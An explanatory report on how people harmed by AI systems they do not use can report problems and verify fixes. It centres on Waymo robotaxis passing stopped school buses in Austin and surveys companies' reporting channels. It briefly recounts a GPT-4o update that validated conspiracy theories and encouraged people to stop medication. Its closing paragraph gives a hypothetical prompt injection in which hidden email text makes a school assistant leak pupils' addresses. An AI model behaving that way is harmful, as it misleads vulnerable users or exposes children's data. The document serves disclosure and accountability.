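# Reporting harmful AI behaviour as an affected third party, and verifying the fix

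## Who the affected third parties are and what counts as a fix

Affected third parties are people and organisations that an AI system harms or puts at risk although they are not its users, customers or developers. For driverless taxis, they include pedestrians, school districts and city governments. Other examples are a person whom a chatbot defames in a stranger's conversation and a loan applicant whose bank scores applications with an algorithm. It is harder for third parties than for customers to get the developer to change what the system does, and to find out whether the change worked.

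A ChatGPT user who dislikes an answer can press the thumbs-down button beneath it, which sends the complaint and the conversation to the developer, OpenAI. The user can also rephrase the question or cancel the subscription. People harmed by an AI system they weren't using may not have these options. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, a driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, and Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries. The child had not ordered a ride, and a school in that position can't complain through an app's trip rating because it has no trip to rate.

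*Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes end users, who use a system for specific purposes, from affected individuals and communities, who "do not necessarily interact" with it. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) uses "affected population" for everyone who should be able to report on a system. For ChatGPT, the paper includes users' loved ones, and for software that writes up doctors' appointments, it includes the patients. A patient harmed by a wrong note has to consider both the developer, which built the software and can change it, and the deployer, here the hospital, which uses the software but may not be able to change it. In other cases one company is both developer and deployer, as Waymo is.

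### What an outsider lacks

Not having an account matters mainly because third parties then lack a transcript and a contract. A user can complain with a transcript in hand, whereas a person whom a chatbot has defamed may have only a friend's screenshot, or just the friend's word. A city that never bought the service cannot cancel it or hold the supplier to terms of service.

Outsiders also rarely know which version of the system they encountered. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI problems and consulted developers while building a common form. The developers said that to repair a model they need its name and version, the channel through which the person reached it (such as a website or another company's product), and the location, since laws differ. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that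 versions are not apparent even to the end users of most commercial models, and that nobody outside can reproduce a problem once the developer has repaired it.

A bystander can usually supply a time and a place, which the developer, but not the bystander, can use to look up the rest. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's description of a defect in how its cars behaved around school buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 introduced the defect, and Waymo replaced that software in stages between 5 and 17 November. During the changeover, two identical cars on the same street could have been running different software, and a bystander could not have told them apart.

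An affected third party may also lack a count of the occasions on which the system behaves well. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in a statement reported by Education Week (2026) that its cars "safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 illegal passings of its buses when it asked Waymo to keep its cars away during school hours. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, explains in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that the buses' stop-arm cameras capture vehicles that fail to stop. There is no comparable count of cars that wait properly. So a week without violations might mean better software or just fewer Waymo cars near buses, and the district would have trouble telling which.

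### Flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a policy, written or unwritten, on safety, security or other undesirable effects. For example, Waymo issued a recall over flooded roads because, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane it could not cross, slow down, and fail to stop. Under this definition, the flaw exists even when the roads are dry and the cars are parked.

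A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, such as the same cars operating on fast roads during a storm. NHTSA noted that Waymo first responded to the flooding problem by tightening its weather limits and updating the cars' maps while it was still developing a remedy. These changes reduced the hazard but did not fix the flaw, so it is useful to distinguish the two.

"Vulnerability" has a looser and a stricter sense. Longpre and colleagues use the looser one, giving "vulnerability" the same definition as "hazard" and explaining that security specialists use the first word and safety engineers the second. The stricter sense, which Cattell and colleagues take from the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, requires a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. They mention an email filter from the security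 company Proofpoint. An attacker who gathered the filter's scores for enough emails could build a copycat model and exploit it. A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus is dangerous, but no attacker is involved, so the case fits badly into a channel built for vulnerabilities.

An incident is an event that has resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. The collision in Santa Monica was an incident, but that does not necessarily mean the car's software had a flaw, since the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. NHTSA opened an investigation.

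Sources disagree on these definitions, and the disagreements particularly affect third parties. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* counts an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm, for instance to health, property, infrastructure or certain legal rights. A robotaxi illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone is an incident under Longpre and colleagues' definition, because it breaks a rule, but probably only a hazard under the OECD's. The definition of "flaw" has a similar problem. Cattell and colleagues define it as unexpected behaviour outside the model's "defined intent and scope", which the developer or deployer sets. Third parties have no say in that scope, and a developer could in principle rewrite it so that the behaviour no longer counts as a flaw. The wider definition, which covers unwritten policies, serves third parties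 better.

### From notice to verification

A complaint that succeeds goes through four steps, which are notice, triage, fix and verification.

Notice means that someone who can change the system, or compel a change, learns of the behaviour. This often happens informally. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the federal inquiry, lists "Media Reports" under "Prompted By". Triage means sorting incoming reports by validity, scope, severity and urgency, and sending each one to someone who can act on it. A fix is any change meant to stop the reported behaviour, whether or not it works. Verification means finding out whether the behaviour has stopped, including in situations that nobody reported.

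The third party takes part in the first step, notice, and can attempt the last, verification. Triage and fixing mostly happen inside the developer, and the third party may see only an announcement. If verification fails, the case returns to notice, as the Austin case has. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which investigates whether a recall's remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents came after the date Waymo said it had finished updating its cars.

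The parties may also disagree about what a fix has to achieve. Waymo believed that its November 2025 update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin district wanted the company to halt operations around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Texas law requires a driver to stop for the bus and stay stopped every time. Cattell and colleagues describe a spectrum that runs from errors everyone expects from machine learning, like the odd junk email that gets past a filter, to "not-even-once" failures. Only a large number of the expected errors would point to a problem. Deciding where a behaviour belongs on that spectrum is partly a judgement about values, over which the developer has no special authority. The choice of standard also affects what an outsider can check.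 One video can show that a car has broken a "never" standard, but testing "better than human drivers" requires the count of good encounters, which Waymo has and the district does not.

### Behaviour and cause

Much of the trouble with fixes comes from confusing the behaviour the reporter sees with the cause the developer repairs.

In Austin, Waymo cars stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove on while the buses still had their lights flashing or their stop arms out. Waymo told NHTSA that the cause lay in an existing feature meant to keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, and after that it sometimes classified a waiting car as being in the school bus's way, so the car moved off. Waymo changed the software so that waiting for the bus took priority.

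On 12 January 2026, about two months after that update, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and then passed it with the stop arms still out. According to NTSB's preliminary findings, the car had sent a remote human assistant in Novi, Michigan, a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Even if Waymo fully repaired the original cause, this would still have happened, and the two events look alike to someone watching from the kerb.

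The freeway cases have the same structure. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A road worker would have reported only that a robotaxi was where no traffic should be.

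A reporter therefore does best to describe the behaviour without diagnosing its cause. NHTSA did this in its opening document, which describes the problem as traffic violations around school buses and does not propose a software cause. If the complaint had been narrower, for example about the prediction change, Waymo could have truthfully answered that it had dealt with the matter while its cars kept passing buses.

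### Kinds of fix

Developers have several ways to stop a behaviour, and outsiders can see very different amounts of each.

| Fix | What the developer does | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Adjusts the model itself, using new examples or feedback | Perhaps a new version name; otherwise only the later behaviour |
| Changed instructions | Rewrites the standing text that a chatbot receives before each conversation | Nothing, unless the developer publishes the text |
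| Output filter | Adds a separate check that blocks certain outputs | A refusal where an answer used to be, for anyone able to try the system |
| Rollback | Puts an earlier version back into service | The return of the old behaviour, often with an announcement |
| New rules for human assistants | Gives different guidance to the staff who advise the system | Almost nothing |
| Operating limit | Keeps the system out of certain places, hours or conditions | The system's absence, which anyone on the spot can check |

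The most visible fixes tend to leave the cause unaddressed. A filter stops a defamatory sentence from reaching the reader, though the model may still produce it. Operating limits are even easier to see. In November 2026, after further incursions into construction zones, California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways, and the company withdrew them from freeways nationwide. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes that withdrawal as the remedy, for the time being, for cars entering closed lanes. Anyone beside a freeway can confirm that the cars are gone, but can't tell from this what they would do if they came back. Weather limits are harder to check, because a bystander doesn't know how much rain should keep the cars away.

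Rollback is an unusual fix because it can remove a cause that nobody has identified. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users complained online that it was validating conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. Dai and colleagues recount that the company withdrew the update about a week later, for which it needed to know only that the previous version was better.

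Changes to human assistance are easy to overlook. Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any given time. New guidance for them could prevent a repeat of the January event without any change to the cars' software, and a bystander would have no way to learn of that guidance.

Developers also combine fixes. In response to incursions into construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software, changed how it handled planned closures and increased the remote assistance available. If the incursions stop, an outsider cannot tell which measure stopped them, or what would happen if the company dropped one. The descriptions can also be vague. "Software update", the phrase in Waymo's recall reports, could mean retraining or a few lines of hand-written code. So it helps to ask about each measure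 by name, as NHTSA did when it emailed Waymo about Austin. The agency asked whether the company had ceased operations at school times, whether it had implemented or developed a software fix, and whether it would file a recall.

### Three borrowed procedures

Third parties have mostly had to make do with procedures that other people designed for other purposes.

Recalls were built for defective goods that a manufacturer has already sold. The hard part is finding and repairing every unit, so the American recall form has entries for the number of vehicles and the dates for notifying dealers and owners. Waymo owned all 3,067 vehicles in its school bus recall, so it had no other owners to notify.

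Bug bounties and coordinated disclosure come from software security. An outsider who publishes a weakness may help attackers exploit it, but keeping quiet leaves everyone exposed. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and goes public after the vendor has had time to fix the weakness. A bounty also pays the finder, which gives skilled outsiders a reason to look.

User feedback systems exist because developers cannot foresee everything people will do with a product. Buttons, ratings and complaint forms let users report what they encounter after release.

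## Worked case: Austin's school buses and Waymo's robotaxis

The school district in Austin, Texas, began with none of these procedures, but it did have a system for ticketing drivers. Staff at a contractor, BusPatrol, review footage from the buses' stop-arm cameras, and the district's own police decide whether a clip shows an offence. If it does, they mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner, as assistant police chief Travis Pickford explains in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (ISD stands for Independent School District). Waymo is the registered owner of its robotaxis, so it was probably getting tickets for these violations before anyone at the district noticed a pattern.

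### August to October 2025: the first violations

In its later recall report to NHTSA, Waymo traces the fault to its software release of 20 August 2025. Austin's schools had opened the day before. Most of the fleet did not get the release until mid-September.

On 22 September, a Waymo car with no safety operator aboard came out of a side street in Atlanta, next to a school bus that was letting children off. The car stopped at first. Then, according to NHTSA, it steered right to clear the front of the bus, turned left across its path, and turned left again to drive down the whole far side. It passed the crossing arm, a bar that swings out to keep children from walking too close to the front of the bus, and then the extended stop arm.

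Someone filmed this on a phone, and the video spread. Waymo's account appears in NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*: the bus was blocking a driveway that the car was leaving, the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, and the car kept a safe distance from the children. (The recall report also has an event on 22 September, which Waymo calls the first known case of the fault. There a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Waymo doesn't name the city, and NHTSA has the Atlanta car stopping rather than slowing, so these may or may not be the same event.)

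NHTSA had this one incident on file when it opened a preliminary evaluation, an early stage of a defect investigation, on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency reasoned that they had very likely done something similar before.

By late October the Austin school district's cameras had recorded 12 violations by Waymo's robotaxis. On 29 October the district's senior lawyer wrote to Waymo, asking it to pay $2,100 in outstanding fines and fix the problem immediately. The next day Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a software correction without waiting for the next regular release.

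The letter may not have prompted Waymo's response. By then, Waymo's engineers had already found the fault while investigating a rise in the rate at which its cars were passing school buses, and NHTSA's inquiry was nearly two weeks old. Waymo's chronology does not mention the district. Phil Koopman, drawing on about 30 years of work on autonomous vehicle safety, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the company reacted only when public pressure started. Waymo credits its own field monitoring with finding the September event, and the dates are consistent with either account.

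### November: the update and the demand to stop

On 5 November Waymo wrote to the district's lawyers that it had made "certain software updates" to improve how its cars behaved around school buses. The lawyers took this as an assurance that the updates were in place and would resolve the issue. But the rollout only began that day, and the last cars got the new software on 17 November.

Austin ISD's reply of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), put the total at 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Three had come to light in the previous two days. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it had done deeper software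 work and could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. It wanted an answer the same day.

Waymo refused the pause and asked for a meeting. It said that the updates had meaningfully improved performance, and that in the incidents the district had identified, its cars had gone ahead cautiously when nobody was in their path. The video of the student is consistent with that last claim, since the student had cleared the car's lane but was still crossing the road. But it is a weak defence, because the law requires drivers to stay stopped precisely since children near a bus are unpredictable. The city could not impose the pause on the district's behalf either, because Texas has barred cities from regulating autonomous vehicles since 2017, as The Texas Tribune notes.

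The letter did get the attention of a regulator with more leverage. Four days later Tanya Topka (2025), head of NHTSA's defects office, cited the district's 19 incidents to Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*.

The district's lawyers pointed out that five of the violations came after Waymo's letter of 5 November, and concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". The complaint about speed is fair, but these five cases don't show that the updates failed. The latest of the 19 violations happened on 14 November, three days before the rollout ended, so all five could have involved cars that hadn't yet been updated.

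There is some evidence that at least one did. Waymo attributes a citation dated 14 November to the original fault. If that is right, the car was running either the old software or new software that didn't fix the fault, and the first seems more likely. Settling this would require matching each citation to the software the car was running at the time, which Waymo can do but the district can't. NHTSA asked Waymo for this information on 3 December in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

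### December: a violation after the update, and a recall

The district's case became much stronger on 1 December, when Waymo received its 20th citation. A district spokesperson pointed out to CBS News that this was after the company had said the problem was fixed. Waymo reports that it had updated every affected car by 17 November, so an unfinished rollout cannot explain this citation.

On 2 December Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the issue, including figures on how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall. Waymo announced it on 5 December, stating, "Holding the highest safety standards means recognizing when our behavior should be better" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). The company again declined to suspend service at school times. The formal report for recall 25E084 reached NHTSA on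 10 December.

The December recall changed nothing in the cars. Its remedy was the November update, which all 3,067 vehicles already had. By Waymo's own report, the update and the recall were therefore one fix, though the company may well have changed the behaviour again in later releases. This matters for reading later criticism of Waymo, because the district complained in January of violations "even after" both, and Koopman counts the recall as a further failed attempt at a fix.

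The report also gives the fullest public account of what went wrong. Put in order, the steps are these:

1. Waymo's software had long included a feature that keeps its cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, a group that includes public buses and school buses.
2. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do.
3. A car would come up to a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and stop or begin to stop, as it should.
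4. While it was yielding, the software would sometimes calculate, using the new predictions, that the car was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
5. The feature from step 1 then took over. To stop being in the way, the car moved off, past a bus that was still loading or unloading.

The old feature and the new prediction method could each have worked correctly when tested alone, but the behaviour appeared when Waymo combined them. The remedy, which prioritises waiting for the bus, addresses the last step. Waymo doesn't say whether it also corrected the mistaken judgement in step 2, though it mentions unspecified "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses.

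Koopman finds this explanation hard to reconcile with the videos. In many of them, he writes, the car does not visibly stop or even slow down, and in at least one it stops only when it is almost past the bus. The recall report covers only cars that were "stopped or stopping". Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, similarly said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop at all before reaching it. Koopman also notes that a bus with its door open and its lights flashing isn't about to move, so the car had no need to get out of its way. He is criticising the car's decision-making there, not Waymo's account of it. His point about cars that never slowed is more serious for that account, because a car that never yielded to the bus cannot have stopped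 yielding for the reason given in step 3.

### Nineteen violations and twelve citations

Waymo tied 12 citations to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. The district had counted 19 violations by the same day in November. (The district's own count also stood at 12 in late October. The two twelves cover different periods and have nothing to do with each other.)

The simplest explanation for the gap is that the district and Waymo were counting different things. The district counted every time a Waymo car illegally passed one of its buses, whatever the reason, while Waymo counted only citations for one defect. At least seven of the violations the district counted therefore fall outside the recall's explanation, and possibly more, since Waymo doesn't say that all 12 of its citations were from Austin.

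Some of the seven may have happened too early to involve the faulty release. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the district's footage from 19 August, the first day of school and the day before that release. A violation in August or early September would most likely have involved older software. Waymo's wording allows for this, since its engineers were investigating "increased rates" of passing school buses, which implies that the rate was already above zero. Others of the seven may be the cars that never slowed down.

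Either way, Waymo never claimed in the recall report to account for everything the district had seen. A reader who took the report as Waymo's answer to the 19 violations would have expected too much from the fix.

### December and January: more violations, and a second cause

In early December Hafezizadeh offered Waymo the use of his buses and a parking lot. The company brought two cars, the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, and they tested for four hours. Waymo later described this as a joint effort to collect data on different light patterns and conditions, which suggests that it was working on how well its cars recognise a school bus's signals. The problem in the recall report is different, because there the car has already yielded to the bus.

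The district listed further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December (the 13th was a Saturday, so that date may be off by a day) and on 12 January 2026. The January violation is the only one since the update for which investigators have published a detailed account, and the recall report doesn't mention its cause.

At about 7:55 that morning, a bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The empty Waymo car was coming the other way and, according to the NTSB, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus then drove past it. While still stopped, the Waymo car sent the remote assistant the query about the bus's signals, and a fourth car went by before the mistaken "No" came back. The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed.

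The November update keeps a car waiting while a bus's signals are on. If a human wrongly tells the software that they are off and the software accepts this, the rule presumably no longer applies. The car can then pass the bus even though the update is working as Waymo designed it.

In December, almost six weeks before this happened, NHTSA had asked Waymo to explain the role of human assistants in deciding whether a car may pass a stopped school bus.

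Two days later, on 14 January, a Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route. On 23 January the NTSB opened an investigation. Waymo and the school district are both parties to it, so they help gather the facts. The district, whose letters in November had met with refusals, was now helping to investigate the company. The NTSB intends to determine a probable cause and issue safety recommendations. Its 3 March report is preliminary, and the agency has not yet explained why the car needed to send its query.

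The NTSB later added another event, from 25 March, when a Waymo car passed an Austin school bus while children were boarding (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*). Waymo said it would continue to work with the district and the investigators.

### How many violations there were

Published violation totals for January 2026 differ, though listing the violations by date resolves most of the disagreement. Education Week gives 23 as of the opening of the NTSB's investigation, FOX 7 Austin and School Transportation News give 24 for mid-January, and Pickford told The Texas Tribune in early March that the district had issued 25 tickets.

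| Date of violation | Running total in Austin | Waymo's update |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to late October 2025 | 12 | Not yet released |
| Up to 14 November | 19 | Rollout under way from 5 November |
| 1 December | 20 | Complete |
| 11, 13 and 19 December | 23 | Complete |
| 12 January 2026 | 24 | Complete |
| 14 January | 25 | Complete |
| 25 March | 26 | Complete |

So 23 was the correct total at the end of December and was probably out of date when the NTSB's investigation began. The totals of 24 and 25 differ because only the second includes the event of 14 January. The 26 in the last row adds the March event to Pickford's 25 tickets and would be too low if there were other events that month. News reports in November 2026 still gave 19, the total from the district's letter a year earlier.

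On this count, 19 of Austin's violations happened before the update was complete and seven afterwards. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more, according to Claims Journal.

### Waymo's side of the case

Waymo has a reasonable case on several points. None of the events it linked to the fault led to a collision, and it maintains that the sensors its cars use to detect and avoid people were working throughout. It decided on a correction within weeks of the Atlanta event and had it in every affected car by mid-November. In January it reported "material improvement" since the update. By November 2026 it said it had received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) presents this claim as referring specifically to school buses. If so, something improved, although the period includes a summer holiday and the company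 has not said which change was responsible.

The comparison with human drivers is more contentious. Human drivers often pass school buses too. The district had issued more than 7,000 citations by January, only 24 of them to Waymo, and on East Oltorf Street five human drivers went past the same bus. Waymo also cites 12 times fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than human benchmarks, but that figure covers pedestrians in general and is little evidence about school buses. In January the company said it was "invested in demonstrating" better performance than human drivers around school buses, and Koopman is right that this is not the same as having achieved it.

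Pickford answered that about 98% of those who got a ticket in the first semester did not get a second one. "The Waymos were not learning," he told The Texas Tribune. He also took Waymo's on-time payment of each ticket as evidence that the company knew what its cars were doing. The fleet can reasonably be treated as a single driver, since the cars run the same software and a correction to one can go to all. However, with many cars on the road at once, the fleet meets far more school buses than any person does, so it has more chances to repeat a violation.

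Koopman instead compares violations per vehicle. He divides 24 violations by a local fleet of roughly 200 cars to get 12%, and estimates the equivalent for human drivers at about 1%. This comparison has the opposite weakness. A robotaxi works for much of the day while most private cars sit parked, so Waymo looks worse than it would if he had counted violations per encounter with a school bus. Neither comparison settles whether Waymo or human drivers drive better around school buses. Koopman also argues, independently of the statistics, that a driver who has passed dozens of school buses without hitting a child isn't allowed to keep doing it, and that Waymo could have kept its cars away from school buses until it had solved the problem.

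### November 2026: NHTSA reopens the question

NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, on 6 November 2026 and closed its original evaluation in favour of it. The agency cited "a large number of reported incidents" and said most of those it had identified happened after Waymo finished its update on 17 November 2025. NHTSA will use the query to assess the remedy and investigate what caused the later incidents, and opening it does not mean the agency has found that the fix failed.

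The agency's "majority" does not match the public record. Austin had 19 violations before that date and seven after. Even if all six of Atlanta's came after, the total would be 19 before and 13 after, so NHTSA must be using a different set of incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) summarises the agency's filing. It reports that the filing lists eight citations from the Austin district, a number that matches none of the district's own totals, and that the filing treats both the number of incidents reported by the manufacturer and the overall total as confidential. Most likely, Waymo's own reports make up much of the difference, perhaps including events in cities whose buses have no cameras.

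A majority after the update also does not necessarily mean that the cars got worse. Almost a year has passed since the rollout ended, compared with about three months between the faulty release and the end of the rollout. Waymo has also expanded since then, starting service in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio in February. The majority does show that some incidents happened after every car had the new software. For people who ride Austin's buses, it matters whether those incidents came from remnants of the original fault, wrong answers from human assistants, or something that nobody has yet identified. Investigators have so far published an explanation for one of the seven.

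## Reporting to the developer, to a coordinator or to a public register

The Austin school district had lawyers, police and bus cameras, and NHTSA was already investigating Waymo when the district sent its first letter. A third party without these advantages usually starts with a web form or an email. Developers run some of these channels, coordinators run others and pass reports on to the companies concerned, and public registers publish a record of what happened. All of them are largely voluntary, so the organisation that receives a report can mostly decide what to do with it.

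### Developers' forms and mailboxes

Anyone can report policy violations or illegal content through OpenAI's *Report Content* without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*. The company asks for a link to the content and, if the reporter thinks it is illegal, the specific law. The reporter should then receive a message confirming that the report has arrived. If OpenAI acts on a policy violation, it promises to notify the content's owner but not the reporter, so a person defamed in a stranger's conversation might have to learn the outcome from that stranger.

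That person may do better with a privacy request. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* lets people with or without an account ask the company to keep inaccurate information about them out of ChatGPT's answers. They have to send proof of identity, their reasons and links to specific chats. Someone who has only a friend's screenshot can ask the friend to create a shared link to the conversation. OpenAI weighs each request against freedom of expression and the public interest, and may refuse. It also warns that it can't independently investigate disputed facts, so a court decision or an official record can help. The procedure covers only personal information, so a school whose term dates ChatGPT gets wrong would have to use the general form. If the error comes from a bad website, it can help to name the site, because OpenAI may filter reported domains so that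 ChatGPT stops relying on them.

Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* invites reports from any "user or member of the public". It offers a form for content that breaks the company's policies or local law, and a mailbox for safety issues. It is less clear which mailbox to use, because Anthropic has given two addresses. In July 2026 it gave users of its services a "usersafety" address for safety issues and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). Its bounty rules of May 2026 send the same kinds of problem to a "modelbugbounty" address. The "usersafety" address seems the better choice for an answer that is simply wrong or biased, since Anthropic lists it for "erroneous, biased, or even offensive responses".

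Google's *Report Content for Legal Reasons* form covers content that breaks the law or violates someone's rights. It requires the content's exact web address, which an answer in somebody else's private chat usually doesn't have. A separate form is for people whose likeness someone else has used Google's AI to put into an image or video. It requires a personal Google account, a minimum age of 18 and a selfie check. A 15-year-old whose classmate has made a fake picture of them therefore can't use it, and the school can't file on the pupil's behalf. If the complaint succeeds, Google may restrict the account of whoever made the image, but getting the image removed requires a separate request.

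Meta's privacy form for the Meta AI app and Vibes, its feed of AI-made videos, is for parents of children under 13 and for legal representatives. Teenagers from 13 to 17 normally have to report for themselves, and Meta warns that in most other circumstances it will not be able to remove a photo on privacy grounds. Meta also provides report links beside individual posts and a form for complaints about a source that its chatbot has used in an answer.

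The firmest promise covers only non-consensual intimate images. Under xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026), people without an account can report intimate images of themselves on Grok, xAI's chatbot, whether the images are real or AI-generated. xAI promises to remove violating images within 48 hours of a valid request and to tell the reporter the outcome. The US Take It Down Act sets the same time limit, which probably explains why xAI is much more definite here than elsewhere. For other violations, xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXSI in its policies, offers a reporting button in Grok and a support address (SpaceXSI, 2026). For content posted on the social network X, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, directs people to X's own reporting tools.

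| Channel | Can someone without an account file? | What it covers | Reply promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, content form | Yes | Policy violations and illegal content | Acknowledgement |
| OpenAI, privacy request | Yes, with proof of identity | Personal information in ChatGPT's answers | None stated |
| Anthropic, form and safety mailbox | Yes | Policy or legal violations; safety issues | None stated |
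| Google, legal form | Not stated | Unlawful content at a specific address | Confirmation with a reference number |
| Google, likeness form | No | Images and videos made with Google's AI | Confirmation, then no updates |
| Meta, report links and privacy form | Not stated | Photos and videos posted by other users | None stated |
| xAI, intimate images | Yes | Real or generated images shown without consent | Outcome |
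| SpaceXSI, support address | Yes, by email | Violations of its acceptable use policy | None stated |

Even a promised acknowledgement may not arrive. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a September 2025 test of OpenAI's content form by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Researchers set up an account for an invented 13-year-old in Dublin and had two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. They reported the 20 most harmful answers separately. In two weeks they received one reply, which came after seven days and didn't identify the report it was answering. The test was small, and all the reports came from one account on one day, so OpenAI may have treated them as a single complaint. Its handling may also have changed since. Because the test involved a registered user, it is only indirect evidence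 about how the company treats outsiders. Still, reporters would be wise to keep a dated copy of whatever they submit.

A bigger limitation is that most of these forms deal with a particular piece of content, and a pedestrian nearly hit by a robotaxi has none to link to. When a complaint succeeds, the company usually removes a picture or blocks an account, but the model may go on producing similar pictures for other people. The safety mailboxes are better for reporting a pattern of behaviour, but Anthropic wants enough detail to replicate the problem, which a non-user often can't supply.

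### Vulnerability programmes

Bug bounty programmes offer reporters better service, but they mostly cover problems other than harmful AI behaviour. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a vulnerability report within three business days and to try to keep the finder informed, but its programme excludes Claude's answers, including harmful content and false statements. Google also excludes jailbreaks and alignment issues from its AI bounty, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, though it encourages people to report them by other routes.

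OpenAI opened a second bounty programme in March 2026 for safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities. It accepts reports of OpenAI's AI agents taking harmful actions, provided the report indicates plausible and material harm (OpenAI, 2026). An affected third party, such as a restaurant whose booking system fills up with false reservations made by ChatGPT agents, might therefore qualify. However, the company addresses the programme to researchers, so a restaurant owner would probably need help from one.

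### What the FLARE-AI survey found

The confusion extends beyond these five companies. For FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems: four forms from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and eight run by security organisations, incident databases and other bodies. They recorded what each system accepts, what information it collects and what happens to a report afterwards. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, showing them prototypes of a common form.

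The shortest form, OpenAI's for security bugs, had 7 fields, and the longest had 53. Only three of the twelve systems accepted anonymous reports. Nine had some route to making a report public, and eight had a process for sharing reports with other organisations. Longpre and colleagues describe five problems:

- People can't find the right channel, or can't tell how it will treat them.
- They can't tell what is in scope, and each system has its own categories.
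- The forms collect different information and often omit what a developer needs to investigate.
- Recipients rarely pass reports on, so the reporter has to fill in several forms.
- Few systems give any guidance on material that is illegal even to possess.

The survey is good evidence about the forms, but much weaker evidence about what recipients do with reports, because Longpre and colleagues did not follow any reports through to a fix. Some details are also out of date. For example, Anthropic has closed its disclosure form, one of the three systems that allowed anonymity, and moved new reports to its bounty programme. The 49 experts were mostly people who build, study or coordinate AI systems. The largest groups were academics, with 14, and people from AI developers, with nine. None came from a school district, city government or patients' group, so the survey would probably have missed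 any sixth problem that such outsiders have.

### Coordinators and public registers

A coordinator takes a report from whoever found a flaw, contacts the companies affected and helps them agree on when to publish. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. In the survey, its reporting form had 13 required fields, accepted anonymous reports and covered any company's products.

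CERT/CC deals with security vulnerabilities, so it suits third parties only when an attacker could exploit the flaw. Suppose a parent discovers that hidden text in an email makes a school's AI assistant reveal other pupils' addresses. A coordinator is useful here because the parent has no contract with the developer and may not know which model the assistant uses, and because the same trick might work on several products.

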